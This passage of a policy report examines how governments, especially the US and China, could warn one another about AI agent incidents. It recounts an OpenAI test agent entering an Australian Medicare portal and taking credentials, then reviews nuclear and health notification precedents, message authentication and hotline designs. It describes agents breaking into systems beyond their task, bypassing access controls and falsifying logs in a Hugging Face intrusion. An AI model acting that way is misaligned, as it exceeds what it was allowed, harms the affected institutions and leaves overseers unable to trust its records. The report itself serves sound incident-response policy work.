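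All of these reports therefore go no further than the company's own directors. If a developer discovered that its agents had entered a foreign ministry's server, it could fix the fault, brief the board and satisfy these four terms without telling the ministry or its own government.

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December, and the White House announced the first deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for controls against models entering systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

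These steps could still lead to more warnings by helping companies notice intrusions they would otherwise miss. Whether companies pass those warnings on will depend on later rules. The next chance to propose such rules is a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February.

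### How did Australia learn about the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. An agent running the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance system. This happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

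Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

| What was happening | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had no internal record of the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
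| Services Australia had the e-mail, but the prime minister's office had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to search its old training and test records. It took another month to report the breach, a delay it later attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It e-mailed the report to an address that Services Australia keeps for public reports of security flaws. Staff read the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox.

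They spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real. On 15 September the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and took the portal offline about half an hour later. The directorate contacted OpenAI the next day, but the call it helped arrange with the company's security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. His complaint was justified, since OpenAI caused much more of the delay than his government did, but the Australian system was slow too. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute also heard only on 19 September. When a minister's aide asked whether anyone had involved the institute, the agency's security chief said no, and the aide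 suggested telling it soon "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Contact between leaders did not help. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week before the e-mail arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

The first report was also wrong, or at least incomplete. OpenAI said in its e-mail that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 18 September officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister and called the incident "low impact". But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a statement from the end of the month in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI maintained that the model had not reached individual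 medical records.

The same statement described activity involving three other Australian bodies, two of them run by the states of New South Wales and Victoria. Much of that activity seems to have involved public data, and OpenAI said some attempts to bypass controls at the health institute had failed. A warning to Services Australia alone would not have alerted the other three bodies, but a national contact could have told all four if it knew whom to call in each state.

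No law clearly required OpenAI to send the e-mail. Nobody was hurt, so California's rule on loss of control did not apply, and New York's law was not yet in force. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. If the victim had been in the EU and the five-day limit had covered this unreleased model, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. Even then, the law would have required OpenAI to tell only the AI Office, and the agency whose portal was open might not have been told.

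Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began by apologising. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon promised immediate notification and regular updates, and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said the company would support a legal duty to report breaches.

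Nine days later another OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, described a more cautious practice, saying the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". The two standards could produce very different delays. Lehane's would allow another month-long wait, because OpenAI had spent the month before its e-mail to Australia becoming confident.

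On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the case. Recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. This is weaker than what CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported, which was that Australia would make companies report immediately when their models go rogue. Albanese said national standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government. Legislation is expected in 2027.

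### Should companies warn foreign governments themselves?

The Medicare warning went directly from an American company to a foreign agency. The main appeal of this route is that it bypasses intermediate offices. The developer has the logs and can answer technical questions. It can also send a warning when its own government has no duty or wish to pass one on.

Several governments want to make the route more dependable. On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI agreed in principle but offered no deadline. Lehane said governments disagree about how much a company should investigate before telling them, and that each should set its own limit within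 common standards. Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that covers incident response, model evaluation and testing standards. In Australia, OpenAI promised a task force with independent local experts to improve notification, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

Such arrangements suit friendly countries where the companies do business, but they would be harder to copy between the United States and China. A company can explain what its software did, but Beijing would also want to know whether an American intelligence agency was involved, and OpenAI can't answer for the US government. Chinese developers also face rules, in force since 2021, that forbid giving details of unpublished software flaws to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a Chinese AI agent entered an American hospital's systems through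 such a flaw, its developer could tell the software's maker how the agent got in, but apparently could not tell the hospital.

A message between governments can include an official denial, and the receiving government knows whom to hold responsible if the denial is false. But this route depends on all the earlier steps. It would probably be sensible to use both routes. The developer would warn the affected organisation at once and copy in its own government, which would then contact the foreign government. The two messages would need a shared identifier, such as a reference number, or officials might think they were dealing with two incidents.

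### Could developers or safety institutes pass the warning on?

Developers can already alert one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In March 2025, the forum announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A government that had found an unidentified agent could benefit, because one question to the forum might reach most of the leading American developers. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to realise they were investigating the same intrusion. A routine for circulating details of an unknown agent might have shortened that delay.

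However, telling the forum does not replace telling a government. Its members share information for their own protection, and a company may be slow to admit to competitors that it has lost control of its agents. The forum also has no Chinese members, so a question sent through it would not reach the developers Washington might most want to ask.

The international network of AI safety institutes has a similar gap, because China does not belong to it. The network started in November 2024 with ten members, the EU and nine countries including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia. They planned to build common methods for testing models, and in December 2025 they adopted a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. Institute staff can understand a technical report and already know their colleagues abroad, so they would make good advisers to an incident channel.

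The Medicare case is discouraging for anyone who wants the institutes to relay urgent warnings. Australia and the United States were both in the network, yet the Australian institute learned of the breach from its own government, nine days after OpenAI's e-mail. The institutes would need staff on duty at night and a right to receive reports from developers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also objects to leaving AI governance to a closed club of technological powers, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her concern was developing countries, which would also need a way to receive warnings because an agent can enter a server in any country.

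### How do governments report nuclear accidents?

Nuclear safety officials faced much the same problem in April 1986. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, hours after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

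The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government of the country where it happens must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It first reports the nature, time and exact place of the accident. It then sends further information as it becomes available, and must respond promptly when an affected country asks for more. Every member names a point of contact that is available around the clock.

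Japanese authorities were in touch with the IAEA about the Fukushima power station on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami. Other governments knew from that first day which plant was in trouble and whom to ask, and the agency could relay official information to other members while the accident was still developing. Japan did less well in April, when the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea and South Korea complained that it had received no warning.

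In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, but no government reported an accident. French and other scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, where Russia has the Mayak nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied an accident there. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so it is debatable whether the convention required a notice. The case resembles an AI intrusion that does little harm but leaves the victim unsure who was responsible. However, an AI agent is much harder to trace than the ruthenium, whose source scientists could estimate from the wind.

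### What does the health system do differently?

Under the International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, each country has a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. When health officials learn of a worrying event, the government has 48 hours to assess it and then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it may be an international emergency.

Officials assess an event using four questions: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. They can therefore report an unexplained illness before they know its cause, and the cause of an AI incident is also usually unknown on the first day.

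The WHO does not have to wait for a government to report an outbreak. It can ask a country's focal point whether news reports and other unofficial information are true, and the country must at least acknowledge the question within 24 hours. This worked well in April 2009. Mexico responded on 12 April to a question about an outbreak of respiratory illness in the state of Veracruz, and six days later the United States reported the first Californian cases of what turned out to be a new influenza virus. The WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April. Mexico suffered for its openness, because several governments then banned pork or suspended flights from Mexico, against the WHO's advice.

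The response to the outbreak in Wuhan was slower. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of the city's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities about it on 1 January, and they provided information on the 3rd, although the rule allowed one day for an initial reply. Even so, by asking, the WHO put the matter on record and got an answer, even though nobody in Beijing had volunteered a report.

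For AI incidents, a right to ask for information, as in the health system, is probably more useful than a duty to volunteer it, as in the nuclear convention, because the victim will often notice first. The nuclear convention is the better model for the message itself because it names the affected countries as recipients and lets the sender write to them directly. Neither arrangement removes the fear of punishment. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time. Governments could make each other a similar promise, such as not imposing sanctions over an accident that the other side reported promptly.

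AI has no equivalent of the IAEA or the WHO to receive a notice and pass it on. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed something close to one in Venice in September 2024. The signatories of their statement, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called on each country to create an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring them together and make sure that countries adopted basic precautions, such as registering models.

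The proposal rightly starts with the developer's own government, which can't tell a foreign government about something it doesn't know. Washington and Beijing could also each name a national authority on their own, while an international body would take years to negotiate. The proposal leaves practical details open, including deadlines and who would call whom. California has already assigned its emergency office to receive reports, but that office answers to the governor, and Beijing will expect to hear from the federal government.

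## How could an AI channel be made reliable and credible?

Even if Washington and Beijing each named a national authority, an alert might reach an office that is empty at night or whose staff need permission to reply. The recipient might also suspect a forgery, or accept that the message is genuine but doubt what it says. Cryptography can help expose a forgery, but solving the other problems depends on having staff on duty at all hours, giving them permission to reply, and providing evidence for the message's claims.

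### Which office should answer?

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The military could staff it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts, proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Military officers are also best placed to find out whether their own forces launched a cyber operation. But most runaway agents would belong to companies, and China has suspended military contacts several times.

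Paul Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an AI safety institution. Both ends of the channel would need such people, who can read a log and question a developer. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into trade. They want both governments to pair senior officials with specialists. An incident channel with an engineer at one end and a diplomat at the other could have the same problem, with much less time to resolve it.

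The nuclear risk reduction centres offer another model. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees merit in it but considers such a centre pointless for AI unless governments also regulate the companies. That goes a little too far, since a centre could still pass on Beijing's questions and any reports that developers volunteered. But if an American duty officer could not require a developer to answer, the officer would often have nothing to send back.

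A duty office modelled on the nuclear centres, with engineers on call and a tested line to the military, looks like the best option. It would have to work at night, because offices in Beijing and Washington that kept ordinary hours would never be open at the same time. When it is 9 a.m. in Beijing, it is 8 p.m. the previous evening in Washington in winter and 9 p.m. in summer. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people, and two posts take about ten once leave is counted. The Pentagon used twelve people for the Moscow link.

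The governments should also name an office, rather than a person, as the contact. The 2013 cyber line to Moscow connected to the White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post that the first Trump administration abolished in 2018. In November 2026, KJZZ reported that Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages.

### How much may the duty officer write without approval?

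If every reply needs approval, a government is less likely to contradict itself or admit something that turns out to be false. But approval takes time and does not guarantee accuracy. Johnson's own message about the *Liberty* misstated what the American pilots were allowed to do.

Jiang's proposal would let officials clarify whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. These answers need different levels of authority. A duty officer can truthfully send "under investigation" within minutes of a question, but "accidental" is a claim about the cause that commits the whole government.

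The two sides could authorise duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message, report that an investigation has begun, and fill in a few facts such as times and affected accounts. Senior officials would still have to approve any statement about cause or responsibility. This would suit Beijing's system better than asking a Chinese officer to improvise, because the leadership would approve the wording once, before any crisis. Either side could abuse this by answering "under investigation" for weeks, so each message should give a time for the next one.

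### Text, voice and translation

Most of the arguments for text are the same as in 1963. An AI incident adds another, because the first messages will probably contain account names, network addresses and times to the second, which people easily mishear.

Voice calls are better than written messages for follow-up questions. Two engineers on a call could establish in a few minutes whether they are looking at the same intruder, while an exchange of formal messages might take hours. They could speak after the first written alert and then send each other a short written record of what they agreed.

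Fixed formats save drafting time, and Al-Sayed thinks designing them would push governments to settle technical and organisational questions they might otherwise ignore. Translation is one such question. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so what a Chinese official intends as "AI safety incident" could be translated as "AI security incident", which sounds much more like an attack. A form with numbered choices, each with an agreed meaning in both languages, would avoid this. The form would also need a space for free text in the sender's own language, since the American reassurance to Russia on 11 September 2001 fitted none of the standard forms.

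### How quickly should an answer come, and when should leaders hear?

The terminal can automatically confirm that a message has arrived, but not that anyone has read it. A person in a staffed office can realistically acknowledge it within 30 minutes, and a first report on the facts might follow within six hours. Short deadlines are risky because a rival may interpret a missed one as hostile. The tightest deadline should therefore cover only the acknowledgement, which a duty officer can send without knowing anything about the incident.

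Leaders should hear at once about the small number of incidents that could lead to war. Melanie Sisson's example was an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Al-Sayed sees a similar danger in military networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, because an agent that entered one for an ordinary reason could appear to be disabling nuclear weapons. She also reads the 2022 American nuclear policy review as suggesting that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack with strategic effects. When an incident affects any of these networks, the duty office should alert the leader's staff while the engineers are still checking.

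A channel between duty officers cannot stop an exchange that lasts seconds. Jiang warns that automated cyber operations could escalate before people can intervene, for example if one country's defensive system reacts to suspicious activity and the other country's system treats the reaction as an attack. Sisson's proposal that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure addresses that danger more directly.

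### How can the recipient know that a message is genuine?

The one-time tape on the original Moscow link shows why encryption alone does not answer this question. It kept messages secret, but a saboteur on the cable could have altered them without reading them. In the earlier example, the letter A travelled as 10101. If the saboteur had changed the second digit, Moscow's machine would have applied its key to 11101 and printed E.

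A digital signature exposes such changes. The sender has a secret key and gives the other government a matching public key in advance. Software first reduces the message to a number, called a digest, which in practice comes out differently if anyone changes even one letter. Take a toy version in which the digest is 4, the secret key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33:

1. The sender raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
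2. The recipient raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.
3. The recipient calculates the digest of the text that arrived. If it is also 4, the signature fits.

If someone had altered the text so that its digest was 5, the numbers would not match. Anyone could work out a secret key this small, so real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, and newer methods aim to withstand quantum computers. The governments could exchange public keys by hand through their embassies, as they did with the tapes, but unlike the tapes, the keys don't need to be kept secret.

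A valid signature is strong evidence that somebody used the right secret key on that exact text, but it does not prove who used the key. A thief might have copied it, or malicious software on the terminal might have shown the officer one message and signed another. An intruder could also record a genuine alert and send it again a month later, so each message needs a serial number and a time inside the signed text.

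The sender can guard against a compromised network by sending the digest over a second route, such as a satellite link or the embassy. A forger would then have to control both routes. But the second route adds little protection if both messages start from the same infected computer. Two commercial services that look independent may also share a cable.

With call-back, the recipient phones the other office on a number exchanged beforehand, never one given in the message. Zardari's staff could have exposed the hoax call of 2008 this way. An intruder who controlled the telephone network might still redirect the call and imitate a familiar voice, so the officers should also read out codes from lists they have exchanged in person. Call-back is the weakest method for a line to Beijing because it depends on somebody there answering.

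Even if all three checks succeed, the message may be false, since a government can sign a lie and confirm it by telephone. The recipient also shouldn't wait for every check before taking precautions. Beijing could tell a power company to look for an intruder as soon as an alert arrived, because the search would do little harm if the alert turned out to be forged. Retaliation, however, should wait until the message is confirmed.

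### What evidence could support a claim of accident?

Evidence of an accident is useful only if an attacker would find it hard to produce.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times and accounts that match the victim's records | The sender has found the right intruder | Whether anybody ordered the intrusion | Little that the victim does not already have |
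| Selected logs from the developer | The agent left a test and chose its own target | What the other logs contain | The design of the test and some of the model's methods |
| A finding by an outside evaluator | Somebody with wider access found no sign of an order | Whether the evaluator saw everything | Little to the other government, much to the evaluator |
| A warning before the victim notices anything | The sender was willing to expose the intrusion | Whether the victim was about to find it anyway | The intrusion itself, and perhaps the flaw it used |

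In an AI incident, agents may falsify the logs, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, so an honest developer could unknowingly send Beijing a false record. Developers can reduce this risk by continuously copying logs to a system the agents cannot change.

They can also send a digest of the full log on the first day and keep the log itself, which would disclose almost nothing at that point. If the two governments later agreed to let an evaluator read the log, the evaluator could use the digest to confirm that nobody had altered it since. But the digest would not show that the log was complete or accurate when the developer made the digest.

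The best compromise between proof and secrecy is to have an outside evaluator examine the whole record and report only the conclusion, but it would be hard to find one that both governments believe. Al-Sayed complains that the United States has little genuinely independent testing and monitoring of AI models. The auditors required under the White House accord will work for the companies that hire them, so Beijing would have reason to discount their findings. Evaluators from a third country might do better if both governments accepted them before an incident, but either government could still reject an unwelcome conclusion, as North Korea did with the UN Command's landmine findings.

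An evaluator who inspected a company's records could not rule out an intelligence agency's involvement, because the agency would keep its orders elsewhere. To judge whether an agency was involved, Beijing would have to rely on Washington's word and on what the agents did. Stealing solutions to a test looks much more like an accident than copying military plans would.

The early warning may be the most persuasive item, because a spy rarely announces an operation that nobody has detected. It is also the hardest to provide, because the developer must notice the incident before the victim does.

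### CATALINK, a proposed hotline for nuclear-armed states

The most developed proposal for new hotline equipment is CATALINK, from the Institute for Security and Technology in California. A report published by the Nautilus Institute (2020) described it as a voluntary system that would supplement existing hotlines and was designed for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a messaging system with three parts. A leader or official would write a text message on the Puck, a simple device used only for this purpose. The Broker would choose a route for the message. One possible route would be the ROCCS, an always-on mesh network that uses several radio frequencies. Each station could relay messages for the others, so traffic could go around a failed station. The designers expect messages to arrive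 in minutes.

The intended users are the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, because a nuclear crisis might involve more than two of them and existing lines mostly connect pairs. The brief also mentions disaster response. To deal with distrust, the designers have published prototype code, and each government would build its own devices from suppliers it trusts. The designers also plan to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as they should. Similar reasoning lay behind the Moscow link's first cipher machines.

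It is hard to judge how close CATALINK is to working. The European Leadership Network and the Institute for Security and Technology said in a joint statement that the project had gone "beyond the conceptual stage" and was ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. But according to Steins in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, a technical workshop in November 2024 was still exploring how to integrate mesh and satellite networks, and the 2026 brief lists further development and design among the next steps. The institute held another workshop in Geneva in February 2026. The Swiss and German foreign ministries support the project with money and diplomacy, but neither country has nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted it. When Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

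There is little published criticism of CATALINK itself, but general objections to hotlines apply to it, including Christian Ruhl's doubts about paying for sturdier equipment before anyone knows why calls go unanswered. The brief names mutual distrust as one cause of the problem. Open code should reassure a government that the device contains no hidden weakness, but it cannot make that government want to reply.

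For AI incidents, Washington and Beijing could borrow CATALINK's open design and its use of several routes, and add signatures and call-back procedures, which the brief does not discuss. They do not need CATALINK itself, because AI incidents mostly call for contact between duty offices rather than leaders, and they should not wait for the other nuclear-armed states to join it.

### What could keep the line open during a political dispute?

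Routine traffic has the longest record of keeping such channels working. The nuclear risk reduction centres kept exchanging notices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Indian and Pakistani officers kept up their weekly calls during the 2002 crisis. The offices running an AI channel could send a test message every few hours and a monthly notice about repaired software flaws. The two Koreas are the counter-example, because North Korea found refusing a daily call a convenient way to protest. Stopping automatic tests would be a less effective protest than refusing calls, because nobody outside the two offices would notice.

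Exercises also have a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which regularly rehearses nuclear accident notification with its members. An AI exercise could include a forged signature or an alert at three in the morning on a public holiday, and measure how long each office took to respond. Every message would need a clear exercise label, given how Moscow interpreted NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. Joint exercises would probably not protect the line, because a government can easily cancel scheduled events, as Beijing did with military talks in 2022. If that happened, each country could still rehearse the domestic half, from developer to duty office, on its own.

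The evidence is mixed on whether keeping the channel away from the military would protect it. In August 2022 Beijing also suspended non-military work with Washington, including climate talks and cooperation against drugs and cross-border crime, while the Russian nuclear centre has survived inside the Defence Ministry. A channel's survival may depend more on what both sides gain from the messages than on which ministry handles them.

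No US–China line is publicly known to include a promise not to suspend it. The nearest precedent is the 1963 memorandum, which required both governments to keep the Moscow link working at all times. Such a promise would be hard to enforce. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the AI channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure with no means of verification or enforcement. Making the promise binding might not be enough, since Russia suspended New START, a binding treaty.

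A separate agreement may protect the channel better than a clause in a larger one. Russia kept giving notice of missile launches after suspending New START because a separate 1988 agreement required it. An AI agreement outside the trade talks could include a sentence requiring both offices to acknowledge messages whatever else the governments had suspended. It would not stop a leader determined to cut the line, but it would give a Chinese duty officer written permission to answer during a dispute.

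### Where would the hours go?

Suppose a developer in San Francisco receives an automatic warning at 6 p.m. on a Friday in December that one of its agents has entered a Chinese power company's network. It is 9 p.m. in Washington and 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The durations below are invented, but each delay resembles one in a real case.

| Step | Unprepared (hours) | Prepared (hours) | What saves the time |
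|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers confirm the intrusion | 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| Company decides to report | 14 | 1 | A rule to report partial information |
| Report reaches a responsible federal official | 20 | 0.5 | A duty office open at weekends |
| Officials check and draft the message | 6 | 1 | A fixed form |
| Superiors approve it | 12 | 0 | Authority given in advance |
| Translation | 2 | 0.25 | Agreed translations |
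| Sending and authentication | 1 | 0.25 | Signatures checked by software |
| A person in Beijing acknowledges it | 24 | 0.5 | A duty office with a deadline |
| **Total** | **82** | **6.5** | |

With preparation, Beijing acknowledges the alert at 4:30 p.m. local time on Saturday, the day the developer found the intrusion, instead of at 8 p.m. the following Tuesday. Duty offices in the two capitals account for 43 of the 75.5 hours saved. Faster authentication saves 45 minutes, so if a government bought excellent equipment and changed nothing else, the acknowledgement would still take more than three days.

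The timetable starts when the developer notices the breach. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no record of the breach for 54 days. With a delay that long, even the best channel would shorten the total delay only from about 57 days to 54. The Chinese power company might notice much sooner, and Beijing could then send a question first. Half an hour later, Beijing would know that an American officer had read the question and begun asking developers about it, though it might wait days to learn whose agent was involved.
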